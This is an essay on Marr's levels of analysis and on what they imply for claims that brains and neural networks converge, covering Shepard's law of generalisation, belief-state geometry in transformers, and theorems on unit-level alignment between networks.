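The word "level" is ambiguous. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) argues that Marr failed to separate two changes of description. The first is a change of grain, in which a single operation is broken into several smaller ones. The second is a change of context, in which a part is described by what it contributes to a larger system. For example, an air valve of the same size and shape is a choke if it sits above a carburettor's fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. The same instruction to store a number at a certain address may also set the carry digit of a sum at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another.

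In the case of addition, moving from Marr's first level to his second both divides the task into smaller steps and replaces talk of numbers with talk of the symbols that stand for them. McClamrock proposes treating the number of levels of organisation in a system as an empirical matter. At any of these levels, one can then ask how the structure works, what it contributes to the whole, and how its basic parts carry out their functions.

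The ambiguity has caused disputes. In 1985 the psychologist Donald Broadbent maintained that psychology's usual explanations belonged at the algorithmic level and that the network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart were therefore only implementation. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their models were the algorithmic ones. McClamrock considers the dispute pointless because a system can have algorithms at several levels of detail. Pillow reports similar arguments over recurrent networks, which could plausibly be put at any of Marr's levels. Pillow would rather ask whether a model describes data or derives what an optimal system would do. *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning* objects that Marr's scheme puts all of neuroscience at the implementation level, although neuroscientists study everything from molecules to behaviour. Bechtel and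 Shagrir answer that Marr's levels are kinds of analysis, which are separate from the nesting of small parts inside larger ones. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, on the search for the physical traces of memories, draws the same distinction but doubts that levels of any sort correspond to something real.

I take McClamrock's point to be a correction more than a refutation.

 

A claim that two systems have converged on the same solution has to specify how detailed the comparison is. Suppose two people use merge sort on a pile of cards. One keeps halving the pile down to single cards, while the other stops at piles of eight and sorts those by inserting one card at a time. They follow the same algorithm in outline but different ones in detail. The comparison also depends on what each part does in the larger system. A neuron and an artificial unit may both respond to vertical edges, and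 so match on any measure of their activity, even though the neuron helps to steer the eyes and the unit helps to tell zebras from horses.

### Goals in a system that nobody designed

The computational level describes a system by its purpose. A cash register's purpose is to add because its designers built it to do that, but the visual system had no designer. To say what vision is for, one would have to work out which abilities natural selection favoured and which are by-products. For example, people read quickly and accurately, but writing is only about five thousand years old, so the visual cortex can hardly have evolved for reading.

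Marr believed that human vision evolved to produce true descriptions of the physical world. Hoffman and Singh (2012) ask why natural selection should have favoured truth when it rewards survival and reproduction. Evolutionary simulations by Berke and colleagues (2022) offer a partial answer. As a perceptual system had to serve more independent goals, the difference between perceiving what is useful and perceiving what is there disappeared. An animal that could feel only whether the temperature was comfortable, for example, couldn't tell whether to look for sun or shade, and the feeling wouldn't help it with other tasks, such as judging whether a pond will freeze.

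If the simulations are a good guide, animals with many goals benefit from encoding the world as it is, and they all live in the same world. A network that only has to label photographs benefits less from doing so and might rely on shortcuts instead. Researchers also know the network's training objective but have only a hypothesis about the brain's, so the premise that both face the same problem is at most as well supported as that hypothesis.

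A related complaint is that researchers can choose the goal to suit the data. It is most often made about Bayesian models of cognition, which calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from its prior expectations and the evidence. Suppose a blurred view suggests that a tree is 10 metres away. If the view and a person's prior expectation are equally reliable, the ideal estimate is halfway between them. A judgement of 8 metres is then optimal for someone who expected 6, and a judgement of 12 is optimal for someone who expected 14, so a modeller who is free to choose the expectation can make either answer rational. The model becomes testable once the expectation is fixed. If it is fixed at 6 metres and an equally reliable view suggests 20, the answer should be 13.

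Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, object to what they call Bayesian Fundamentalism, which neglects psychological mechanisms, and recommend a Bayesian Enlightenment that combines rational analysis with those mechanisms. *Post hoc rationalism in science* extends the criticism to any theory used to declare people's judgements optimal after the results are known. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) reply in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that no such fundamentalism exists. They say that Bayesian modellers do study algorithms and neural circuits, pay close attention to the structure of the environment, and compare rival models rigorously.

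Bechtel and Shagrir point out that Marr wanted to know which function a system actually computes, while Bayesian modellers work out which one it *should* compute and assume that the system comes close. Marr's framework therefore supports the Bayesian approach less than it may seem to. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* is harsher, and accuses the field of switching between Marr's levels to avoid being tested. Whether or not that is fair to the Bayesians, researchers who study convergence could easily do the same. If they look for a shared algorithm and don't find one, they can still say that the two systems share a problem, even though they assumed this at the start.

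### Problems too hard to solve

Some computational-level theories imply that people solve problems that no physical system could solve in the time available. Suppose that people decide what to believe by looking for the most coherent set of beliefs. Some pairs of beliefs support each other, so it is better to accept or reject both, while other pairs conflict, so it is better to accept just one. The most coherent set satisfies as many of these preferences as possible. With $n$ beliefs, there are $2^n$ ways to divide them into accepted and rejected. At a billion a second, checking them all would take about 37 years for 60 beliefs and about 40 trillion years for 100. Better methods are often faster, but a method that was fast in *every* case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

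The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij concludes that theories of the mind should be limited to functions that a mind could feasibly compute. She calls this requirement the tractable cognition thesis. *When prediction fails*, a paper on stress, likewise treats limits on what a system can compute as part of the computational level.

Defenders of an intractable theory usually reply that people only approximate the ideal. This doesn't always help, because for some problems an answer guaranteed to be close to the best is as hard to find as the best one. A better reply is that people may face only the easy cases. If only five pairs of beliefs conflict, they involve at most ten beliefs, and there are at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to accept or reject them. For each of these, a standard fast method finds the best way to accept or reject the remaining beliefs, even if there are hundreds. The theory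 must then also claim that conflicts are rare, which psychologists can check.

An intractable function cannot be what a brain and a network both compute. They may be computing two different approximations to it, in which case describing them as solving the same problem hides a difference between them. Yet tractability also gives the convergence argument some support. Limits on energy or wiring vary with the hardware, but exponential growth in the number of steps is a problem for neurons and chips alike. In the coherence example, a machine twice as fast could check every division for only one more belief in the same time. Very different systems therefore share this constraint, although it usually leaves more than one feasible method.

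### Learning and evolution

Marr's levels describe a finished system but not how it came about, which Poggio eventually considered a serious omission. As Pillow recounts, Poggio's revised list of 2012 has seven levels, with evolution and learning among the additions, and Poggio was sure that Marr would have agreed about learning.

The omission matters for convergence because showing that a solution is good does not show that any process will find it. Suppose ten designs stand in a row, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 2, 9 and 8, and a process keeps moving to the higher-scoring neighbour until neither neighbour scores higher than the current design. It stops at the 7 if it starts at any of the first seven designs, and at the 9 if it starts at any of the last three. Two such processes with independent random starting points will end at the same design 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).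 In about 84 per cent of those cases the shared design is the 7, so an observer who assumed that shared solutions are the best ones would usually be wrong.

Qian and Pehlevan's 40 recurrent networks all learned the same solution, although others existed. This seems to be a real case of convergence that came from the learning process. Evolution and gradient descent both proceed mostly by small changes, which might lead them to similar solutions, but they change different things and keep different things fixed.

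Learning may not need a level of its own, though. A learning process also handles information, so we can ask Marr's three questions about it: what it is meant to improve, by which rule, and with what machinery. An explanation of why systems resemble each other would then have two parts, one about the problem the finished systems solve and one about the process that produced them. This would change Marr's scheme very little, but it means that the task alone can't explain the resemblance.

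### Levels as an analogy with machines

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that the levels are in the brain. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, observes that Marr introduces them using only machines as examples, then moves on to nervous systems without comment. Daniel Dennett had noticed that they match the stages of an engineering project: deciding what the device should be able to do, working out in the abstract how it could do it, and building it. Treating a brain as though someone had designed it that way lets scientists ignore most of its detail, just as a Python programmer can ignore the underlying machine code.

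The main argument that brains permit this comes from Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, and each time a watchmaker adds one, there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. Someone who assembles the whole watch in one go will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, while someone who builds it from stable units of ten parts will succeed on about 90 per cent of attempts at a unit. Simon inferred that evolution, too, must build complex things out of fairly independent units, which scientists can then study one at a time.

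Chirimuuta replies that evolution gives existing parts new functions, often without removing their old ones, so influences run in all directions between large and small structures. One of her sources for this is a paper by Leonardo Bich and William Bechtel, though Bechtel also defends Marr's levels with Shagrir. The parts of a computer that process information are distinct from those that hold it together, but this may not be true of a brain. For example, biologists long thought that glia, the numerous brain cells that don't fire impulses, only kept neurons supplied, but this now appears to be wrong.

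She thinks scientists can keep using levels, which may be indispensable to people with limited minds, but should stop inferring that brains *are* computers. Her argument raises two problems for claims that brains and artificial networks converge on similar solutions. First, a circuit with several functions solves several problems together, so a network trained on just one of them does not face the same problem. Second, some of the resemblance may come from the description, because anyone who describes a brain and a network as if an engineer had designed both is likely to describe them in similar terms. One way to test this is to disable the corresponding part in each system and see whether the shared description predicts what goes wrong.

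Artificial networks don't fit the analogy very well either. Nobody designs their inner workings in stages, and many lack the separate modules of a conventional program. Chirimuuta grants that this makes them more like brains than older machines were, but thinks it also makes them less useful for explaining brains, since the point of the comparison was to explain something obscure using machines that people understood because they had designed them.

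## Predictions derived from the structure of the problem

A claim about a shared problem is easiest to test by first working out what a good solution must look like and then looking for it in systems that have little else in common. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use the computational level to make such predictions. At least two are exact formulas, one for how people and animals generalise from experience and the other for what a system must keep track of to predict a sequence.

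### Shepard's law of generalisation

A bird that falls ill after eating a butterfly has to decide which other butterflies to avoid. If it avoids too few, it will be poisoned again, and if it avoids too many, it will go hungry. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that all such generalisation follows one curve, in which the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls exponentially with the distance between them. He meant this universal law of generalisation to hold for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe.

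The law uses psychological distance. Blough describes a typical experiment from 1956, in which Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres. Pigeons in such experiments peck less as the colour moves away from the one they learned, but equal steps in wavelength need not look equal to a pigeon. Shepard therefore used multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli on a map so that pairs the subject confuses more often lie closer together. The method doesn't assume an exponential curve, and a single map has to fit all the pairs, so the data could contradict the law. For example, if B lies between A and C on a line, and generalisation has a strength of 0.5 from A to B and 0.4 from B to C, then an exponential curve requires a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from A to C.

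Shepard found the curve in data from people and pigeons, and Ken Cheng reported it in honeybees in 2000. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, by Shepard and Kannappan, summarises the explanation, which starts from the fact that objects come in natural kinds, such as species, whose members share hidden properties like being poisonous. Each kind occupies a *consequential region* of the psychological map. After eating one bad butterfly, the bird knows that the region includes that butterfly, but not where the region lies or how large it is.

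In one dimension the region is an interval. Put the familiar stimulus at 0 and the new one at a distance $x$, and suppose the interval has length $s$. If every position that covers 0 is equally likely, the interval also covers $x$ with probability $(s-x)/s$ when $s$ is greater than $x$, and never when it is smaller. Averaging over all possible lengths, with a prior $p(s)$ for how likely each one is, gives

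$$g(x)=\int_x^\infty p(s)\,\frac{s-x}{s}\,ds.$$

Now suppose the bird knows only the average length of such intervals. The distribution that assumes the least beyond that (the one with maximum entropy) is proportional to $e^{-ks}$. But a long interval is more likely than a short one to cover the familiar stimulus, in proportion to its length, so the intervals that do cover it follow $p(s)=k^2 s\,e^{-ks}$. The $s$ then cancels:

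$$g(x)=k^2\int_x^\infty (s-x)\,e^{-ks}\,ds=e^{-kx}.$$

Shepard and Kannappan say that the result depends remarkably little on the prior. The values of $g(x)$ for three priors, all with an average length of 2, bear this out except when the bird is certain of the length:

| Prior for the interval's length | $x=1$ | $x=2$ | $x=3$ | $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s\,e^{-s}$ | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
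| Any length from 0 to 4, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Always exactly 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the prior, assuming a consequential region rules out bell-shaped curves. Differentiating $g$ twice gives $g''(x)=p(x)/x$, which is never negative, so the curve cannot have a rounded top. Almost any curve that starts at 1 and falls ever more gently to 0 can be derived from some prior, so deriving the exponential requires the extra assumption about sizes. Shepard had been reporting the exponential since the 1950s, so the derivation explained a curve he already knew.

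Frank (2018) notes in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* that exceptions to the law often follow a Gaussian curve. Perceptual noise might explain some of them, because an animal that can't tell two very close stimuli apart will respond to both equally, which flattens the top of the curve.

### The same curve from other problems

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derives the law without natural kinds. A sensory system can transmit only a limited amount of information, so it sometimes mistakes a stimulus $x$ for another stimulus $y$. Let $L(x,y)$ be the cost of that mistake. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with limited channels, gives the pattern of errors that keeps the average cost as low as possible:

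$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{\,s L(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $q(y)$ is how often the system reports $y$ overall, $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $s$ is now a negative number that depends on the channel's capacity. Shepard's measure of generalisation compares the confusions between two stimuli with the correct responses to them:

$$G=\sqrt{\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid x)\,p(y\mid y)}}.$$

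Substituting the first formula into the second cancels every $q$ and $Z$. If mistaking $x$ for $y$ incurs the same loss as mistaking $y$ for $x$, and correct responses incur none, the result is $G=e^{\,sL(x,y)}$. Generalisation therefore falls exponentially with the loss from a confusion. A loss proportional to psychological distance gives Shepard's law, while a loss proportional to the square of the distance gives a Gaussian curve like Frank's exceptions.

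Sims fitted this to nine sets of human data, on taste, shapes, vibrations on the skin, the stiffness of objects, loudness, musical timbre, colour, consonants and the length of lines. The fit was almost perfect, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Sims estimated the costs from the same confusions that the theory was meant to explain, and for any pattern of confusions there is some set of costs that makes it optimal. (Setting $L(x,y)$ to $-\log[p(y\mid x)/q(y)]$ does it.)

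Sims treats three further predictions as the real test. The first is that the steepness of the curve should depend on how much information gets through. In a 1955 experiment, listeners identified consonants through six levels of noise, and the steepness changed roughly as the theory predicts, with no adjustable parameters. In another experiment, people judged the loudness of tones for money. The estimated costs became lopsided only when the experimenter penalised overestimates more than underestimates. Shepard's version cannot represent this asymmetry because its distances are the same in both directions.

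The last test involves JPEG, the standard format for compressing photographs, which sometimes replaces one pixel value with another. Sims found that these "confusions" also fall off exponentially as the squared error increases, although a compression program does not have to tell poisonous prey from safe prey, as an animal does. Plotted against the error itself, the same curve would be bell-shaped.

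Frank derives the same curve another way, from the requirement that a perceptual scale should work the same way after it is shifted or stretched. When several problems lead to the same curve, we can't infer which problem two species share from finding the curve in both. The most general derivations are also the least informative about any particular animal, because they apply to nearly anything that limits its errors efficiently.

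Later tests have mostly supported a curve of roughly this shape. Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple artificial stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2024) reports strong evidence for the law in three sets of natural images, using 214,200 judgements of similarity and 390,819 judgements of generalisation. Because the two kinds of judgement were collected separately, the distances between images don't come from the same answers as the curve. The result was less clear in *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), where pairs of people settled on ways to describe abstract tangram figures and then described new ones. A quadratic curve fitted best, followed by an exponential mixed with a quadratic and then a plain exponential, while a straight line fitted much worse.

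Shepard's original theory covers only generalisation from a single example in a continuous space. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) recasts it as Bayesian inference to cover several examples and other kinds of stimuli. *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (Poth, 2022) argues that the Bayesian account complements similarity-based explanations rather than replacing them.

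None of these derivations determines which algorithm a system uses. Shepard and Kannappan built a network with 20 input units, one for each stimulus along a line such as pitch, and hidden units that each stand for a possible region. Stimuli that are closer together share more regions, and training the network on one stimulus produced an exponential generalization curve. The network implements the theory directly, because they made its connections weaken exponentially with region size. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes a network that instead stores features and pairs of features, and it also produces an approximately exponential curve. A pigeon and a person that both show this curve could be using either of these algorithms or another one.

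### Tracking a hidden process

Shepard's law is about behaviour, whereas the theory of optimal prediction has implications for representations. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and this training objective also yields predictions about their errors. Ku and colleagues point out that a system can predict the next token by extracting the information in earlier tokens that is relevant to later ones. For some sources of data, one can calculate exactly what that information is.

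A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states, which an observer can't see. At each step it moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits a token that depends on the state. One such process, Mess3, has states A, B and C and tokens *a*, *b* and *c*. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its state with probability 0.6, or each of the other two with probability 0.2.

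An observer who knows these rules but has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is *a*, multiplying each state's probability by its chance of emitting *a* gives 0.200 for A and 0.067 each for B and C. Dividing these by their total, 0.333, gives updated probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose *b* comes next. The process may have moved in the meantime, so the probability of A is now 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, and B and C have 0.26 each. Multiplying by the chances of emitting *b* and dividing by the total gives 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. If the tokens had arrived in the opposite order, A would have 0.51 and B 0.32, so it isn't enough to count tokens. In general, if $\eta$ is the list of probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token $x$, the update is

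$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total. Researchers call the list $\eta$ a belief state.

A good predictor needs more than the odds for the next token. Consider a process that repeats the cycle 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts watching midway and sees "01" knows that the random bit is next, but one who sees "10" can't tell which position in the cycle comes next. After either history, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 following "010" and 1 following "100". A system that treated "01" and "10" alike because they give the same immediate odds would make avoidable mistakes one step later.

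In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this theory to predict what they would find inside a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The points for all possible Mess3 histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3 tokens without showing it the states. They then used linear regression to look for the triangle in the network's residual stream, the running list of numbers (64 in this network) that each layer reads and adds to, and found the fractal there.

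Several checks make it unlikely that the regression itself produced the pattern. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. They also tried a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its belief states give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token odds. The close match with belief states appeared only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

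This seems to me better evidence than Shepard's curve, because the theory predicted an elaborate pattern before anyone looked for it. But only part of what Shai and colleagues found follows from the problem. An ideal predictor must distinguish histories with different futures, but it need not store the difference in a form that linear regression can read. They mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear layout has something to do with training. They also did not test whether the network uses Bayesian updating to get from one belief state to the next.

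### Other architectures

If the problem explains the geometry, other kinds of network should develop it too. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found the same geometry in transformers and in three kinds of recurrent network, which read one token at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. One of the three was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Untrained networks matched the geometry poorly, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

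The title refers to two further processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate. A short list of numbers can still predict them if the numbers don't have to be ordinary probabilities. These numbers follow the mathematics of a single quantum bit for one process but not for the other, although the networks ran on ordinary computers. In transformers and LSTMs, similarities between representations matched these short descriptions with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. An approximation using ordinary probabilities, based on the last three tokens, reached only 0.36 to 0.56. The networks therefore share a compact summary of how the past bears on the future, which for Mess3 happens to be a list of probabilities over states.

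The argument from a shared problem covers only systems that solve the problem well. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, gave every sequence a new hidden Markov process, whose probabilities the network had to read at the start. Transformers matched the ideal predictions almost exactly, as did Mamba, a newer design that also carries a memory forward but adjusts its updates to the input. LSTMs failed, even though they had 4.77 million weights to the transformer's 2.68 million. An LSTM trained on one process can build that process's update rule into its weights, but here it would have had to assemble a new rule for each sequence. Because the LSTMs failed, the argument doesn't apply to them on this task.

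### How attention distorts the update

In Bayesian updating, each belief state depends on the one before. A recurrent network can compute these states in order, one token at a time. A transformer instead uses attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a single layer of attention can do with Mess3 and compared this with trained networks.

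Their answer is that attention starts from the probabilities before any token and adds a separate correction for each token:

$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_j)-\pi\big].$$

$\pi$ is the starting list, $S_d$ is the state at position $d$, and $z_j$ is the token at position $j$. With the probabilities used above, a correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step into the past, because the process has had more time to change state. The trained network's attention weights decayed at the same rate.

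Adding corrections gives different results from Bayesian updating. After two *a*s in a row, the sum gives state A a probability of 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. After a long run of *a*s, the sum approaches 0.93, while the correct value levels off at 0.82 because each new *a* adds less information than the one before. Plotted for all histories, the sums form a different fractal from the correct probabilities. Piotrowski and colleagues found the sums' fractal in the network immediately after attention. The next part of the network, which handles each position separately, then transforms it into nearly the correct shape.

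They also predicted which processes this method would handle poorly. If the process moves between states often enough, a token's influence switches sign at every step, so evidence for A now is evidence against A one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single set of them (an attention head) can't represent the alternation. A transformer with one head did worse on such processes, and adding a second head, which supplied the negative part, fixed the problem.

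A transformer and a recurrent network can reach the same representation through different steps. The problem explains the geometry of that final representation, while the attention mechanism explains the steps the transformer takes to reach it, much as Marr would have expected.

The way a network learns also affects which representation it arrives at. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes, with each token encoding the outputs of all five. Representing beliefs about the processes jointly, with a probability for every combination of states, takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes $5\times 2=10$. Both representations preserve all the information when the processes are independent, and the transformers needed about 11 dimensions to capture 95 per cent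 of the variation in their activity.

Then the researchers randomly corrupted some of the tokens, which makes uncertainty about one process depend on uncertainty about the others. Tracking the processes separately now reduces accuracy, but the networks still began by doing so and added dimensions later, only when the corruption was heavy enough. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less consistently. This looks like the learning bias that Qian and Pehlevan found in their recurrent networks.

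### From toy processes to text

Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, so nobody can calculate the right belief states for ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got around this by adding a known hidden process to generated text. While Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but occasionally moved to a neighbour. A smaller transformer trained only on this text partially tracked the ideal belief state ($R^2$ = 0.49). It picked the right direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of Gemma.

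A transformer could reach most of this score without learning about the ring, since one trained on text in which the direction jumped at random still scored 0.41 on the same documents. But the first transformer had also learned something about the ring. Of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight items in a circle, the true order best fitted its average activity for the eight directions.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger Gemma 2 9B for triangles and similar shapes without planting any. Five of 13 candidates passed a test of whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. Pushing the model's activity towards a corner also seemed to change the text as expected in only one of the five, whose corners appear to stand for the third, first and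 second person. But its second-person corner was unreliable, and one of the random groups scored nearly as well when Levinson pushed it (0.36 against 0.42), so Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

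## Theorems about when two networks must match

For a process like Mess3, researchers can calculate what a good predictor must track and then look for it in a network. Nobody can do this for object recognition. Yamins and Nayebi try to get around this by proving that two networks must match if both solve a hard enough task without waste, whatever their solution is. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable", but the theorems hold under conditions that real networks and brains may not meet.

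### Matching by mixture and matching by unit

The theorems are about the weighted sum (plus a constant) that each unit computes before it applies its nonlinear rule. Let $z^A$ be the list of these sums in one layer of network A, and $z^B$ the list in a layer of network B. The two layers are *weakly aligned* if every sum in B is a fixed mixture of the sums in A, plus a constant, and the mixing loses no information:

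$$z^B(x)=T\,z^A(x)+a\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

They are *strongly aligned* if each unit $j$ in A has its own partner $\pi(j)$ in B with the same sum, up to a constant factor $\alpha_j$:

$$z^B_{\pi(j)}(x)=\alpha_j\,z^A_j(x).$$

Suppose A has two units with sums $z_1$ and $z_2$, while B's two units compute $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. The layers are weakly aligned, because adding or subtracting B's numbers and halving the result gives A's. They are not strongly aligned, because neither of B's units is a multiple of either of A's.

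Neuroscientists who compare networks with brains often test only for weak alignment, using linear regression. But some of the best-known resemblances involve single units. Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, prefer stripes of a certain width and orientation, and units with similar preferences appear in the early layers of networks trained only to label photographs. Each unit corresponds to one axis in the space of possible activity patterns. Researchers call an axis *privileged* if it has a special status that leads other networks or brains to have it too. It is not obvious why privileged axes should exist, since a layer whose units each carried a mixture of the original units' signals could hold exactly the same information.

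### Why a kink gives a unit away

Yamins and Nayebi's answer is easiest to follow for the ReLU, the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, so it has a kink at zero. In the example, A's kinks lie along the lines $z_1=0$ and $z_2=0$, while B's lie along the diagonals $z_1+z_2=0$ and $z_1-z_2=0$.

As $z_1$ rises through zero with $z_2=3$, A's first unit switches on, so anything that depends on it starts to change at a different rate. B's sums are 3 and −3 at that point, far from zero, so neither of its units switches and its output keeps changing at a steady rate. The next layer of each network takes weighted sums of these units, and mixing those sums without losing information can't remove a change in rate or create one. The two networks therefore can't be weakly aligned at the next layer.

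So if two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their kinks must be in the same places. Each kink is where one unit's sum equals zero, and two linear sums that equal zero in the same places must be multiples of each other. The units therefore match one to one. The softplus, $\log(1+e^t)$, is a smooth version of the ReLU that curves most sharply around zero, and Yamins and Nayebi use that curvature to identify the units. For the softplus, the factor $\alpha_j$ must be 1.

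Only a *used* unit leaves this sort of trace. A ReLU unit is used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its kink and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A unit whose sum is never positive always outputs zero, and one whose sum is never negative passes the sum on unchanged, so the network doesn't need the nonlinearity in either case. The theorem also requires the kinks of different used units to be distinguishable.

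This gives a way of measuring how hard a task is. Fix the network's design, choose a layer $\ell$, and decide how much error $\varepsilon$ is acceptable. Then the difficulty is the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any such network can do the task:

$$m_\ell(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\ \text{some network with at most }k\text{ used units in layer }\ell\text{ has error}\le\varepsilon\}.$$

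Theorem 1 says that if A and B are exactly weakly aligned at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, every used unit in layer $\ell$ of A has a distinct partner in B. If A's error is at most $\varepsilon$, it must have at least $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ used units, so

$$\text{share of A's units with a partner}\ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell},$$

where $d_\ell$ is the width of A's layer, meaning the number of units in it.

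Suppose a network must use at least 80 units in a layer to do the task. If the layer has 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80 per cent of them match. If it has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 8 per cent. The true share could be much higher, because a wide network may use far more units than it needs, and the theorem guarantees a match for every unit used. But in that case the guarantee comes from the weak alignment at the two layers rather than from the task, and that alignment still needs an explanation.

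The measure $m$ can rank any two tasks by difficulty once the design, layer and acceptable error are fixed. This improves on the definition of difficulty that Cao and Yamins gave in 2021, which could not rank chess against translation. Theorem 1 shows that two networks already alike in a loose sense must also be alike in a strict one. It doesn't show that a harder task has fewer solutions, because $m$ counts units, not solutions.

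Exact alignment never happens in practice, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a soft version. Let $\omega_\ell$ be the typical error when a mixture of A's sums predicts B's sums at layer $\ell$, and count two units as matching if they agree with a score of at least $\theta$, where 1 is perfect. Then

$$\text{share matching}\ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}-\frac{\big(\|W\|\,\omega_\ell+\omega_{\ell+1}\big)^2}{\kappa^2 d_\ell}.$$

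Here $\|W\|$ is the most that the weights leading to B's next layer can magnify a difference, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on $\theta$ and on the family of networks. If 80 of a layer's 100 units are necessary and the expression in brackets equals 1, the guarantee drops only from 80 to 76 per cent when $\kappa$ is 0.5, but disappears when $\kappa$ is 0.1. The proof shows only that $\kappa$ is greater than zero, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated it for any real architecture.

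### Working backwards from the output

Their second main result, the zippering theorem, requires weak alignment at only one layer, such as the last. The units of each earlier layer must then match too, one layer at a time back towards the input.

At each step, the theorem compares two descriptions of the same function:

$$b+\sum_j v_j\,\varphi(g_j(x))=\tilde b+\sum_i \tilde v_i\,\varphi(\tilde g_i(x)).$$

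The left side describes a layer of A, after the mixing that aligns it with B, and the right side describes the corresponding layer of B. Each $g_j(x)$ is the sum in one unit of the layer below, $\varphi$ is the nonlinear rule, and the $v_j$ and $b$ are weights and a constant. Since the two sides are equal, they have the same kinks. If each unit produces a kink that no other unit on its side produces, some unit on the other side must produce that kink too. Under the theorem's conditions, this pairs up all the units, so the layer below is strongly aligned, and the same argument can be applied one layer further down.

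Two networks with the same outputs need not match layer by layer if they contain layers that do nothing. The ReLU, written $\rho$, obeys the identity $\rho(t)-\rho(-t)=t$, so two units can pass a number on unchanged. Adding a layer of such units near the start of one network and near the end of the other would preserve their outputs but put the layers in between out of alignment.

Yamins and Nayebi therefore require each compared layer to be *minimal*. In the ReLU version, every unit must have a kink of its own that affects the next layer, no two units may have sums that are multiples of each other, and no group of units may cancel out to leave only a constant. Unused units and exact duplicates do little harm, because one can delete or merge them before the comparison. Extra units that do something distinctive are a bigger problem, because the other network need not have them.

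In a deep ReLU network, the layers below a unit bend the boundary where it switches on into many flat pieces. For their ReLU proof, Yamins and Nayebi also have to assume that all the pieces belonging to one unit in A match pieces of a single unit in B, and they acknowledge that this assumption is blunt. They get further with the softplus by extending the functions to complex numbers. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro suggested the right notion of minimality for that case and the proof of a key step.

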